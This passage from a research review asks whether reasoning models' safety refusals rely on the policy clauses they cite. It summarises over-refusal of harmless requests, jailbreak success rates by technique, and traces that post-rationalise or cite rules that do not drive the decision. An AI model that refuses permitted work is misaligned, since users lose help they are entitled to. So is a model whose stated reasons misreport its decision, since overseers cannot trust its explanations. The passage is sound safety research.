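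Model size could also matter. Ri and colleagues' four main models have between 7 and 21 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than many frontier models. They found the same hidden-state pattern in Qwen3-32B but didn't test that model with partial traces or with reasoning switched off. They also point out that larger models aren't always safer.

#### GPT-OSS at different effort levels

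A more direct test would run one deliberatively aligned model on the same safety benchmarks at different levels of reasoning effort. OpenAI tested GPT-OSS's abilities this way, but the model card's safety tables give only one score per model. Some of the ability tests are still informative, and the table shows GPT-OSS-20B's scores.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
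| **AIME 2025 (competition maths, no tools)** | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 |
| **MMLU (general knowledge)** | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| **τ-bench, retail** | 35.0 | 47.3 | 54.8 |
| **τ-bench, airline** | 32.0 | 42.6 | 38.0 |
| **HealthBench Consensus** | 84.9 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

τ-bench is the most relevant, since it requires a model to follow a company's written policy. More effort raised the retail score by almost 20 points, while the airline score peaked at medium effort. The policy is in the prompt, and the tasks also involve planning and using tools, so we can't attribute the gains to better use of the rules alone. HealthBench Consensus grades health conversations against criteria that several doctors agreed on, and there the score fell slightly as effort increased.

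Ri and colleagues' results suggest that for most requests in their tests, refusing is more like answering general knowledge questions, where most of a model's ability is already there at low reasoning effort. Some borderline requests could be more like competition maths, where performance depends heavily on reasoning.

### Training on policy-grounded reasoning

Training models on better reasoning might improve their judgement, even if the reasoning of existing models doesn't. Ri and colleagues applied six training methods to each of the four models. STAR-1 is the closest to specification-reasoning training because it fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples with reasoning based on safety policies. The refusal gap in the table is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses minus the share of harmless requests that it refuses, so a larger gap means the model distinguishes the two better.

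| | ASR before → after | ORR before → after | Refusal gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 86.9% → 41.0% | 6.0% → 45.5% | 7.1 → 13.5 points |
| **Olmo-3-7B-Think** | 70.6% → 39.2% | 21.2% → 49.8% | 8.2 → 11.0 points |
| **Phi-4-Reasoning** | 47.3% → 35.8% | 38.5% → 45.3% | 14.2 → 18.9 points |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 28.6 → 13.5 points |

STAR-1 made the first three models refuse both kinds of request more often. Their refusal gaps also widened somewhat, but that is weak evidence of better judgement. A model that refuses almost nothing, as Qwen3-8B did, must have a small gap, and the gap can widen just because the model starts to refuse more of everything.

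STAR-1 had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS-20B. The model went from complying with about a quarter of the harmful requests to almost three quarters, and its refusal gap halved. It refused far fewer harmless requests, but mainly because it refused far less in general. SafeKey, which adds training objectives to STAR-1's, had nearly the same result, with an ASR of 71.0% and an ORR of 19.4%.

Training a deliberatively aligned model on policy-based reasoning from another source made it much less safe. This doesn't mean that policy-based reasoning is harmful in general. OpenAI's pipeline uses filtered traces from the model it is training and then applies RL, whereas STAR-1's traces come from elsewhere and there is no RL stage. Ri and colleagues also kept each method's training settings the same for all four models, and those settings may have suited GPT-OSS-20B badly.

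The source of the traces seems to matter. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own traces, lowered GPT-OSS-20B's ASR to 18.8% but raised its ORR to 52.3%. Two other methods that use a model's own outputs did worse on both measures. STAIR left the ASR almost unchanged at 26.4% and raised the ORR to 68.6%. RAPO, whose RL stage rewards safety reasoning suited to the level of risk, raised the ASR to 44.0% and the ORR to 67.5%. None of the six training methods or the three methods that insert safety prompts during reasoning improved both measures in any of the four models.

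After training with STAR-1 and SafeKey, the AUROC of the probe's early predictions of the decision fell by 0.11 on average. The traces changed direction less often, but the number of changes that affected the answer stayed about the same. The decision may have depended a little more on the reasoning, or the models may just have become less predictable. After ThinkSafe and STAIR, the probe's early predictions were as good as before, and the traces contained fewer changes of direction, both those that affected the answer and those that didn't.

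Both explanations can account for the collapse in GPT-OSS-20B's refusals. Training on STAR-1 could have replaced the model's usual traces with ones that no longer recalled the right rules, if it had relied on recalling OpenAI's policy, or directly weakened a disposition, if it had relied on that instead. To help distinguish the two, researchers could give the STAR-1 version the original model's traces, cut off before the verdict, and check whether the refusals return.

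## Whether the clause a model cites changes its answer

A reasoning trace can influence an answer even if the policy clause it cites does nothing. Research on retrieval systems, which look up documents and cite them in their answers, has a definition that helps here. According to Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

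- the cited document is among those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document causally influenced the statement

A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and correctly cite a document that says so. But it could very likely have given that answer without the document, and it may have picked the document afterwards because it matched the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Readers can't detect it because the answer and citation look the same either way.

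To test whether a model cites documents it didn't use, researchers studied Command R+, which was trained to cite retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without context to other documents, and had the model answer again. When it repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document 57% of the time if it had previously judged that document relevant but not cited it, 55% if it had cited the document for something else, and 12% if the document was random. The added phrase alone doesn't support the statement, so the model was apparently matching words. This shows that the model can cite a source without using it, but not that it produced 57% of its ordinary citations this way.

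The same conditions apply to a cited policy clause, which must be in the specification, support the decision, and have influenced it. The first condition can fail, since OpenAI warns that GPT-OSS, like gpt-oss-safeguard, may hallucinate policy language in its traces. The second can be checked by reading the text carefully. *ConsisGuard* (2026), for example, scores whether a guard model's rationale applies the policy correctly and whether the decision follows from the rationale. A model that decided first and then wrote a good justification could score perfectly on both. OpenAI's claim that its models are "right for the right reasons" depends on the third condition, and testing that requires changing the clause.

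### Swapping the legal authority

Courts also justify decisions by citing rules, and legal datasets record which decisions were right. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case fixed and changed which legal authority they asked about in the prompt. They tested seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four benchmarks. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict.

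| | The model's task | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECHR** | Say whether the facts violate an article of the European Convention on Human Rights | The article on private life for the one on torture | 31.0–58.6% |
| **SCOTUS** | Say whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to an area of law | Criminal procedure for economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| **ContractNLI** | Say whether a non-disclosure agreement contains an obligation | One obligation for another | 43.3–50.0% |
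| **CaseHOLD** | Pick the legal conclusion that fits a citation, from five options | The name of the cited case for "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their responses. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority does not reliably indicate whether the verdict depends on it. That seems right, if only because the prompt required the models to name one, and a model that almost always does so will name an authority whether or not it affects the verdict.

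#### When an unchanged verdict is correct

The percentages in the table are hard to interpret because the right verdict often stays the same after a swap. Sadhu and colleagues describe a prisoner whose private medical letters were read by staff. A model should find a violation of the article on private life and no violation of the article on torture, so its verdict should change when one article is swapped for the other. But if the facts violated neither article, "no violation" would be correct for both.

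The right comparison is therefore with how often a perfect model would change its verdict, which is usually far below 100%. In ContractNLI, the right answers differed for only 12 of the 30 documents, so a perfect model would have changed 40% of its verdicts. The tested models changed theirs slightly too often. In SCOTUS, half the sampled opinions were about criminal procedure, and each opinion belongs to just one area. A perfect model would therefore have changed at least 50% of its verdicts, and more if any of the other opinions concerned economic activity. Llama-3.3-70B, which changed 76.7% of its verdicts, was also the most accurate model on this benchmark (96.7%), so its rate could be close to ideal.

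On CaseHOLD, a model's answer should ideally never change. Only the name of the case was changed, while the surrounding text and the five options stayed the same, so the correct option did too. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the excerpt may contain everything a model needs, which would make the name redundant. A low rate of changed answers here is therefore not evidence of unfaithful reasoning.

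To address this, they also looked at cases where the right answers differ, so a perfect model would change its verdict every time. The table shows how often the five models tested on all three benchmarks changed their verdicts in the original sample and in these cases.

| | ECHR, original | ECHR, answers differ | SCOTUS, original | SCOTUS, answers differ | ContractNLI, original | ContractNLI, answers differ |
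|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 33.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 31.0% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 58.6% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 40.7% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 36.7% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

These results are better evidence that verdicts depend too little on the authority, but ordinary legal mistakes could also produce an unchanged verdict. Suppose a model considers each authority properly and answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the other. Its two verdicts will differ if it gets both right or both wrong:

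P(verdict changes) = p² + (1 − p)²

Qwen3-8B was 76.7% accurate on ContractNLI, so it would be expected to change 64% of its answers. It changed 66.7%, so its accuracy is enough to explain the result. Llama-3.1-8B was 92.9% accurate on SCOTUS, which gives an expected rate of 87%, but it changed only 51.7% of its verdicts. Qwen3-8B was 88.9% accurate on ECHR, which gives 80%, but it changed only 48.1%. On these court cases, both models seem to have given the same verdict on the same facts too often, whichever authority the prompt named. This calculation assumes that a model is equally accurate on both questions and that the second set of cases is no harder than the first, and both assumptions may be false.

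In a check in the other direction on ContractNLI, Qwen3-8B changed 8 of the 12 verdicts that should have changed and 5 of the 18 that shouldn't have. With so few documents this is only suggestive, but the model seems to use the clause imperfectly rather than ignore it.

#### Baselines and sample size

Some verdicts would change after any edit to the prompt, so Sadhu and colleagues also reworded the question on the ECHR cases without changing its meaning. This changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of verdicts, compared with 31.0% to 58.6% when they swapped the article. The difference for individual models is 17 to 35 points, so swapping the article has some effect beyond that of rewording the question.

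They also replaced the article with a placeholder that has no legal standing. This changed 10.0% to 51.7% of the ECHR verdicts, and for both Qwen3 models it changed more verdicts than the real alternative did. The placeholder isn't a clean measure of noise, though. Half the cases involved a violation of the original article, so a model that judged them all correctly and then sensibly found no violation of a non-existent provision would change 50% of its verdicts.

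In another test, the researchers hid an instruction in the facts of the case, telling the models to find a violation. Five models gave that verdict 73.3% to 96.4% of the time, but they would often have done so without the instruction, which changed only 18.5% to 41.4% of their verdicts.

Each condition had just thirty cases per model. Qwen3-14B's figure of 31.0% on ECHR has a 95% confidence interval from 13.8% to 48.3%, and most of the differences between models aren't statistically significant. A second pair of authorities for each court gave figures between 33.3% and 65.5%, so the general result doesn't depend on one choice of articles.

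#### Naming the authority before deciding

Sadhu and colleagues also decoded a provisional verdict from each model's hidden states at the end of every sentence. They considered the model committed once this verdict stopped changing. No model ever committed before naming the authority.

The experiment's design made it almost certain that the rule would come before the decision, an order that seems to favour recall. The prompt required the models to name the authority in their opening sentence, which they usually did, and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence. Ri and colleagues measured earlier, with a probe that predicted refusals from the first token of the trace.

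The biggest limitation of this evidence on policy recall is that the models had not been trained to recall a specification. Their prompts included the authority and instructions to name it. Sadhu and colleagues had hoped to include GPT-OSS-20B but dropped it because of a software error. They also changed the authority in the prompt and let the model write a new trace, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the citation in the trace.

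### Altering the reasoning itself

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, edited what a model had written before its decision. In one task, the model marked a student's chemistry answer against a checklist of true-or-false items, each worth points, and added up the score. If a researcher changes an item from true to false, the score should fall by a known amount. The other tasks were checking a claim through sub-questions, checking a statement against a table, and working out a short program's output step by step.

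Across twelve models, decisions usually matched the model's own intermediate steps more often than they followed edits to those steps. On three of the four tasks, the share of cases in which the decision matched the steps fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points when the researchers also required a match after the edit. Most of the problem disappeared when the models passed the edited steps to a tool that computed the result, so some failures may have come from difficulty working out the result rather than from disregarding the edit.

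The failures depended on whether a model could reach the answer another way. Llama-3.1-70B's agreement on the chemistry task fell only from 70% to 64%, because the score depends on the checklist. Qwen3-32B's agreement on the programming task fell from 66% to 24%, probably because the model could work out the output from the program itself.

Policies contain both kinds of case. A model can refuse a blatant request for a bomb recipe without consulting any clause, much as Qwen3-32B could ignore the edited steps. An airline's baggage fee is more like the chemistry score, because common sense doesn't determine it. The same model might therefore depend on a recalled clause for some requests and, for others, cite one that doesn't affect its answer.

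Somov and colleagues switched off the models' ordinary reasoning, so their results concern structured notes rather than free-form traces. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) intervened on the traces of twelve open-weight reasoning models, including both GPT-OSS models. Their benchmark has 7,186 problems in seven areas, including 1,082 legal questions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the model's trace and let the model continue.

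They counted a model as faithful on a problem if it passed three tests:

- without the planted argument, its reasoning and answer agreed
- with the planted argument, its reasoning and answer formed a coherent whole, so the model either followed the argument or explained what was wrong with it
- the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer changed

The test excluded problems where the planted argument supported the conclusion the model would have reached anyway. By this standard, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. The models did best on legal questions, where 70.2% of outputs were faithful, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 59.1% on those and GPT-OSS-120B scored 39.6%. Across all seven areas, these two models scored 32.1% and 27.5%, among the lowest of the twelve models, while Qwen3-32B scored 73.3%.

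Most failures were of the second test, not the third, so they are weak evidence that deliberatively aligned models pay little attention to their own traces. The GPT-OSS models often stopped following the planted argument as soon as they began to write, without saying what was wrong with it. That makes the trace incoherent as an explanation, but it is a reasonable way to treat a bad argument that the model didn't produce. The third test has a similar problem. Under Han and colleagues' formula, a model fails if it identifies the planted error and returns to its original answer, because the answer hasn't changed.

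Han and colleagues' comparison of training stages bears more directly on the question about specifications. In two model families, reinforcement learning (RL) after SFT lowered the score, from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. They attribute the drop to rewards that depend on the format and the final answer, not on whether the trace leads to that answer. The RL stage of deliberative alignment also bases rewards on answers and not traces, so it might make a model's decision depend less on the clause it cites. Alternatively, the scores may have fallen because RL made these models better at recovering from planted mistakes.

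#### What fixes GPT-OSS-20B's answer

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* used traces that the models wrote themselves. It generated five traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, then five answers from each trace, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). GPT-OSS-20B's answers from the same trace hardly varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.003. But a finished trace usually contains a decision about whether to comply, so this doesn't show that a rule in the trace affected the answer.

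They then chose 32 requests on which different traces led to different outcomes, kept successively longer opening portions of each trace, and regenerated the rest ten times. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the outcome was often settled after one sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it settled more gradually, so a rule stated partway through could still affect it. But these requests were deliberately unusual. On a broader set, Ri and colleagues found that most changes of stance came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

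The DeepSeek results also show that an edit can easily mislead. When the model's trace began as if the model were trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft, it complied almost fully, with an average score of 0.98. When the trace began with a statement that someone was asking how to do it, the score was 0. Neither opening states a rule. If a researcher replaced a policy clause and the answer changed, the cause could be an equally incidental feature of the new wording.

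### An experiment on the recalled clause

To test whether a recalled clause affects the answer, a researcher could edit the clause in a specification-trained model's own trace, have the model continue from there, and compare the result with that of an equally long edit unrelated to the rule. The answer should stay the same after an irrelevant change and change in the corresponding way after a relevant one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call these properties invariance and equivariance in *Position*.

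Li and colleagues removed violated rules from guard models' prompts. They also tested a change that should not matter, putting the same rules in a different order, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Without a control like this, a researcher could mistake a model's general sensitivity to prompt changes for sensitivity to the rule.

#### A worked example

Suppose a specification allows a model to explain how locks work but not to give step-by-step instructions for picking them. A user writes that they have lost the key to their garden shed and asks how to pick the padlock. The model's trace first describes the request, then states the rule, and then decides to explain the mechanism and suggest a locksmith. The researcher cuts the trace just before the decision and prepares five versions:

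- **Unedited:** the trace stays as it was.
- **Irrelevant edit:** the rule stays, but a sentence of the same length about the shed changes.
- **Deleted:** the rule goes, and the researcher regenerates the rest of the trace until the rule no longer reappears.
- **Inverted:** the trace now states that the policy allows step-by-step instructions.
- **Swapped:** the trace now states that the policy allows step-by-step instructions only if the user owns the lock.

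The researcher generates 100 continuations from each version and counts how many give step-by-step instructions. The swapped version needs a second request, identical except that the user doesn't say whose shed it is. The table gives invented results for three models that behave identically when nobody edits their traces.

| | Needs the rule | Obeys the rule but doesn't need it | Ignores the rule |
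|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| **Irrelevant edit** | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| **Deleted** | 55% | 7% | 6% |
| **Inverted** | 85% | 80% | 8% |
| **Swapped, user owns the lock** | 82% | 78% | 7% |
| **Swapped, owner not mentioned** | 10% | 9% | 6% |

The effect of each edit is its result minus the result of the irrelevant edit. For the first model, deleting the rule adds 49 points and inverting it adds 79, as the recall explanation predicts. Neither edit has much effect on the third model, which is what the disposition explanation predicts.

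The second model is the most likely to cause confusion, because inverting the rule adds 74 points but deleting it adds only 1. The model follows whatever rule is in its trace, but it would have made the same decision without one. Its good behavior on this request therefore comes from a disposition. The inversion result alone would look like strong evidence for recall, so a study that only inverted clauses couldn't tell this model from the first.

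The swapped version tests whether the model responds to the rule's content. A sentence containing the word "allows" might make a model more permissive in general, and it would then give instructions to both users. The first two models give them mainly to the owner, so they are applying the condition.

#### Making the edits fair

Requests near a boundary in the policy are the most informative. If the trace included a claim that the policy allows bomb recipes, a safe model might ignore it as an obvious mistake, as the GPT-OSS models did with many of RFEval's planted arguments. This would show that a strange sentence can't remove some of the model's limits, but it wouldn't show that the model ignores plausible rules. The researcher should also include requests that the policy allows and make the rule stricter, to see whether recall affects over-refusal.

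The new clause should also read like the model's own writing. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, handwritten sentences had no effect on the next part of the trace 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences that the model had generated at that point. A researcher could sample many continuations where the rule appears and keep those that state it differently. OpenAI's warning about hallucinated policy language suggests that GPT-OSS will sometimes produce such variants. It may rarely state the opposite of a rule, so the researcher would still have to write some edits by hand.

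The edit must cover every statement of the rule and any verdict that comes before the cut. In a published GPT-OSS-20B trace about equipping a fentanyl laboratory, the model describes the kind of content that is off limits, then writes "This is definitely disallowed", and only then names the policy on illicit behavior. Changing only the sentence that names the policy would leave the rule's content and the verdict in place. The model would probably still refuse, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

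Whoever writes the edits shouldn't know how the model answered. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) takes this precaution in a similar test on medical records. When a model judges a patient ineligible for a clinical trial, a second model removes the reasons it cited from the patient's chart without seeing the original verdict. After a further check validates the new chart, the first model judges the patient again. If it still finds the patient ineligible, the reasons it cited can't have been the only ones that mattered. Likewise, if a model still refuses a request after a researcher removes every clause it cited from the policy, something else was enough to make it refuse.

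The number of requests matters more than the number of continuations, because we learn nothing about other requests by sampling 100 continuations from one trace. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction with 30 requests, and about 3 points with 1,000.

The researcher would estimate how much of the gain depends on recall by deleting the rule from traces for a large, representative set of requests. Suppose training had cut violations by 35 points and deleting the rules raised them by 5. With the trained weights and the rest of the trace unchanged, explicit recall would then account for about a seventh of the gain.

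No published study seems to have changed a policy clause that a specification-trained model recalled from its weights, then checked whether the model's answer changed. The closest studies edited prompts or planted whole arguments in traces. GPT-OSS-20B is the obvious candidate for this experiment because it sometimes names a policy in its traces without being prompted to.

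## What changes when reasoning is left out of the training data

Leaving reasoning out of the training examples tests what the reasoning text taught the model, while turning off a finished model's reasoning tests whether the trace helps with the current request. Medical students may diagnose better after reading cases with the reasoning written out, even if they never recite those cases as doctors. Similarly, traces that explain why certain requests are dangerous could give a model a disposition to recognise such requests without recalling the policy, even if the training text was full of rules.

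In the simplest version of the experiment, a researcher takes examples that contain a request, a reasoning trace and an answer, deletes the traces, and trains a second copy of the model on the requests and answers alone. The second copy therefore gets no practice at stating rules.

The second copy also has much less text to learn from, and it may stop reasoning about harmful requests. The two copies can therefore differ in whether they reason before answering as well as in what they learned. To separate these effects, the researcher could turn off the first copy's reasoning too. If the first copy was still safer, the reasoning text must have taught it a disposition that works without written reasoning. The experiments below compare models as they normally run, so either difference could explain a loss of safety.

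### Deleting policy-based reasoning

The most direct test comes from *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the training set of the same name that made GPT-OSS-20B less safe. The researchers wrote policies for eight categories of harm, drawing on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 then answered about 41,000 harmful requests with the matching policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored each result for safety, use of only the relevant rules, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 results got full marks, and the researchers chose 1,000 of them to cover a range of topics and sources. This resembles the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, except that the traces come from a model other than the one being trained.

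They then trained models on these examples with and without the traces. The table gives the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks. The R1 models are DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, and the chat models normally answer without reasoning.

| | Before training | Trained with reasoning | Trained without reasoning | Share of gain kept without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-1.5B** | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% | 34% |
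| **R1-7B** | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% | 71% |
| **R1-8B** | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 87% |
| **Qwen 1.5B chat** | 81.6% | 94.1% | 94.9% | 106% |
| **Qwen 7B chat** | 80.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 128% |
| **Llama 8B chat** | 85.0% | 91.4% | 97.7% | 198% |

The 7B and 8B models kept most of the gain when reasoning was left out of the training data, so Wang, Tu and colleagues go too far in concluding that reasoning models need safety reasoning in their training data. Reasoning mattered more for disguised requests. Without it, R1-7B kept 84% of its gain on StrongREJECT's harmful requests but only 44% on WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. A model may be able to learn to refuse blatant requests from the refusals alone, but need the reasoning to recognise the same harm in disguise.

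The chat models did better when the training data left out the reasoning. This suggests that models learn more from examples in the format they already use. If so, some of the R1 models' drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the missing explanations.

The researchers also tried to test whether citing policy matters. Two R1 models trained on STAR-1 gave safe responses 25.2 percentage points more often than the same models trained on 1,000 examples from SafeChain's dataset, whose traces don't cite policies. But STAR-1 was also more strictly filtered, and lower-scoring policy-citing examples beat SafeChain's by only 13.4 points. STAR-1 also contains only harmful requests, while SafeChain includes harmless ones. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that R1-7B refused 30.0% of harmless requests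 after training on STAR-1, compared with 0.4% after training on the 1,000 SafeChain examples. Some of the apparent benefit of citing policy may therefore come from general caution, which fits what Ri and colleagues found for STAR-1 and ThinkSafe in most of their models.

### Fixed refusals and short traces

Long traces don't seem to be necessary. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four models on 1,000 safe responses to jailbreaks and 100 responses to harmless requests, varying the reasoning in the safe responses:

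- **Default:** R1's ordinary reasoning, filtered for safety.
- **Long:** R1's reasoning with instructions to look for harm and refuse without wavering.
- **Short:** a brief trace from GPT-4o, with instructions to consider harm.
- **Checklist:** a trace from GPT-4o that checks the request against eight categories of harm.
- **None:** an empty trace, followed by the same one-sentence refusal every time.

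The table gives the ASR, averaged over plain harmful questions, PAP and PAIR.

| | Before | Default | Long | Short | Checklist | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-7B** | 63.3% | 38.0% | 6.7% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 63.3% |
| **R1-8B** | 60.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 7.3% | 34.7% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 60.0% | 58.0% | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| **R1-32B** | 52.0% | 31.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 26.7% |

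The short traces worked about as well as the long ones, although GPT-4o wrote them without a written policy. Zhang, Loye and colleagues describe part of these traces as policy verification, but GPT-4o could only check requests against its general knowledge of what is harmful. A large safety gain therefore didn't require examples of recalling a particular specification. The checklist is closer to policy recall, but it lists only category names, without rules for applying them.

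R1-7B gained nothing from the fixed refusals, although it kept 71% of its gain when trained on STAR-1 without the traces. One difference is that STAR-1 still had answers that R1 had written for each request. Another is that the examples from Zhang, Loye and colleagues included harmless requests with reasoning. R1-7B may therefore have kept reasoning about harmful requests too, and so never used the refusal it had learned to give after an empty trace. Counting how often it still wrote a trace for them would test this.

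The larger R1-32B kept only about half of its gain, so the loss doesn't simply shrink with model size as the STAR-1 results had suggested. Qwen3-14B is the exception. With fixed refusals, it complied with almost no harmful requests and refused only 4.0% of harmless ones. But removing the reasoning also lowered its score on programming problems from 63.9% to 25.9%.

Training on fixed refusals can improve safety more than training on policy-based reasoning. In and colleagues tested DirectRefusal, which trains a model to write a stock sentence about not answering and then refuse. All five R1 models, from 1.5B to 32B, complied with fewer harmful requests after this training than after STAR-1. For R1-8B, DirectRefusal gave an ASR of 10.6% and an ORR of 18.8%, compared with 17.6% and 21.2% for STAR-1. However, the models trained on STAR-1 were better at maths and programming. R1-7B averaged 71.2%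 after STAR-1 and 55.8% after DirectRefusal.

*ThinkSafe* found a much worse trade-off for DirectRefusal. R1-8B refused 50.0% of harmless requests after DirectRefusal training and 12.0% after STAR-1. The two papers differ in both training and scoring, so the harm from leaving out reasoning seems to depend heavily on how the models are trained and scored.

### Reasoning with no policy to recall

ThinkSafe's own method doesn't use a written policy. For harmful requests, the prompt includes a statement that the request is harmful and an instruction to refuse. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer, and a guard model removes unsafe results. The model is then trained on the rest, with the added text removed from the prompt. It also generates answers to harmless requests as usual.

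The ablation removed the traces only from the refusals. The paper's safety score is an average of four error rates, so lower is better:

Safety average = (harmful-response rates on three benchmarks + ORR on XSTest) / 4

| | Before training | Trained with safety reasoning | Trained without safety reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-7B** | 43.7% | 29.5% | 44.4% |
| **R1-8B** | 39.1% | 19.1% | 33.7% |
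| **Qwen3-0.6B** | 48.2% | 29.6% | 27.0% |

Without reasoning in the training data, R1-7B lost its entire gain and R1-8B lost about three quarters of its own. These models had no policy to recall, so the losses can't come from failing to recall one. This makes it hard to treat the value of reasoning in training data as evidence for policy recall, because the reasoning can be just as valuable when it contains no policy.

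The smallest model became slightly safer when trained without the reasoning, but its average score on maths and science fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. R1-8B's average fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. The paper suggests that these declines came from mixing examples with and without reasoning. If so, the ablation is also a poor measure of what the models learned from the reasoning.

The safety average also doesn't show which kind of error increased. R1-8B's score rose by 14.6 points, but an increase in its ORR from 1.6% to 60% would produce that rise even if the model complied with no more harmful requests than before. DirectRefusal raised the same model's ORR to 50.0%, so over-refusal could well account for much of the change.

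#### Guidelines about how to reason

In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared training base Llama models on refusals with and without reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning traces with guidelines in its prompt, and the researchers removed the guidelines before training. In the main experiment, the guidelines mostly covered how to reason, such as breaking a problem into steps and considering several angles, rather than what to allow. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on 5,000 harmful and 30,000 harmless requests.

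| | 8B, refusals only | 8B, with reasoning | 70B, refusals only | 70B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain harmful requests** | 3.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| **Jailbreak templates** | 45.5% | 4.0% | 70.0% | 4.0% |
| **Cipher attack** | 58.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% | 0.0% |
| **Requests in the past tense** | 50.0% | 17.0% | 40.0% | 19.0% |
| **Persuasion** | 92.0% | 44.0% | 72.0% | 38.0% |

As with STAR-1, including reasoning in the training data helped a little on plain requests and much more on disguised ones. The models trained with reasoning also wrote out their reasoning during the test, so we can't tell how much of the improvement would remain if they answered directly.

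Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that models already have the relevant safety knowledge from pretraining and that bare refusals fail to bring it out. As evidence, they sampled 64 answers to each request from the 8B model trained only on refusals, and counted an attack as failed if any answer was safe. The attack success rate on jailbreak templates fell from 45.5% to 5.0%. But this test is very lenient, because a model that refused at random 5% of the time would give at least one refusal in 64 tries about 96% of the time.

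Their other evidence is stronger. They put a new guideline about invented roles and scenarios in front of requests from the PAIR attack, which often uses such scenarios. The attack success rate fell from 68% to 14% for the 8B model trained with reasoning, and from 58% to 4% for the 70B one. For the models trained only on refusals, it stayed at 96% for the 8B model and fell from 94% to 84% for the 70B one. Training on reasoning thus seems to leave a model able to use a rule it is given, while after training on bare refusals, new text hardly changes the model's behavior. This test doesn't address whether the model trained with reasoning also uses rules recalled from its weights.

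### Removing one step at a time

A reasoning trace has several parts with different functions, so deleting the whole trace doesn't show which part matters. In and colleagues built R1-ALT from traces with three steps. The model restates the request, judges in one sentence whether it is harmful and why, and then either continues to solve the problem or stops with a stock sentence saying that no further consideration is necessary. They trained on about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests and removed each step in turn. Each table cell gives the ASR followed by the ORR.

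| | R1-7B | R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | 82.2% / 0.0% | 83.5% / 0.4% |
| **All three steps** | 14.3% / 31.6% | 4.8% / 14.0% |
| **Without restating the request** | 1.7% / 20.4% | 1.6% / 14.0% |
| **Without judging harm** | 31.5% / 18.8% | 15.6% / 19.8% |
| **Without the decision to stop or continue** | 8.5% / 45.2% | 4.1% / 18.0% |

Removing the judgement of harm reduced safety the most, but R1-7B still kept 75% of its reduction in ASR and R1-8B kept 86%. Without the judgement, the harmful examples contained little more than a restated request and a sentence that ended the reasoning, so the models were trained to respond with almost no reasoning. R1-7B also refused fewer harmless requests, so the judgement seems to have partly made it more cautious in general. R1-8B did worse on both ASR and refusals of harmless requests, so the judgement seems to have helped it tell harmful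 and harmless requests apart.

The judgement step gives a reason but doesn't quote a rule, so it is more like assessing a case than recalling a policy. The experiment has no version in which this step quotes a rule.

The balance of examples affected behavior even more than the steps did. When In and colleagues trained R1-7B on the three-step traces with no harmless requests, its ASR was 2.3% and its ORR was 84.4%. With 500 harmless requests, its ASR was 73.4% and its ORR was 2.0%. The reasoning had the same structure both times, so the mix of examples must have set the model's general willingness to answer. More data did improve its judgement, though. With 3,000 examples, its ASR was 10.4% and its ORR was 2.4%.

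#### Connecting the judgement to the answer

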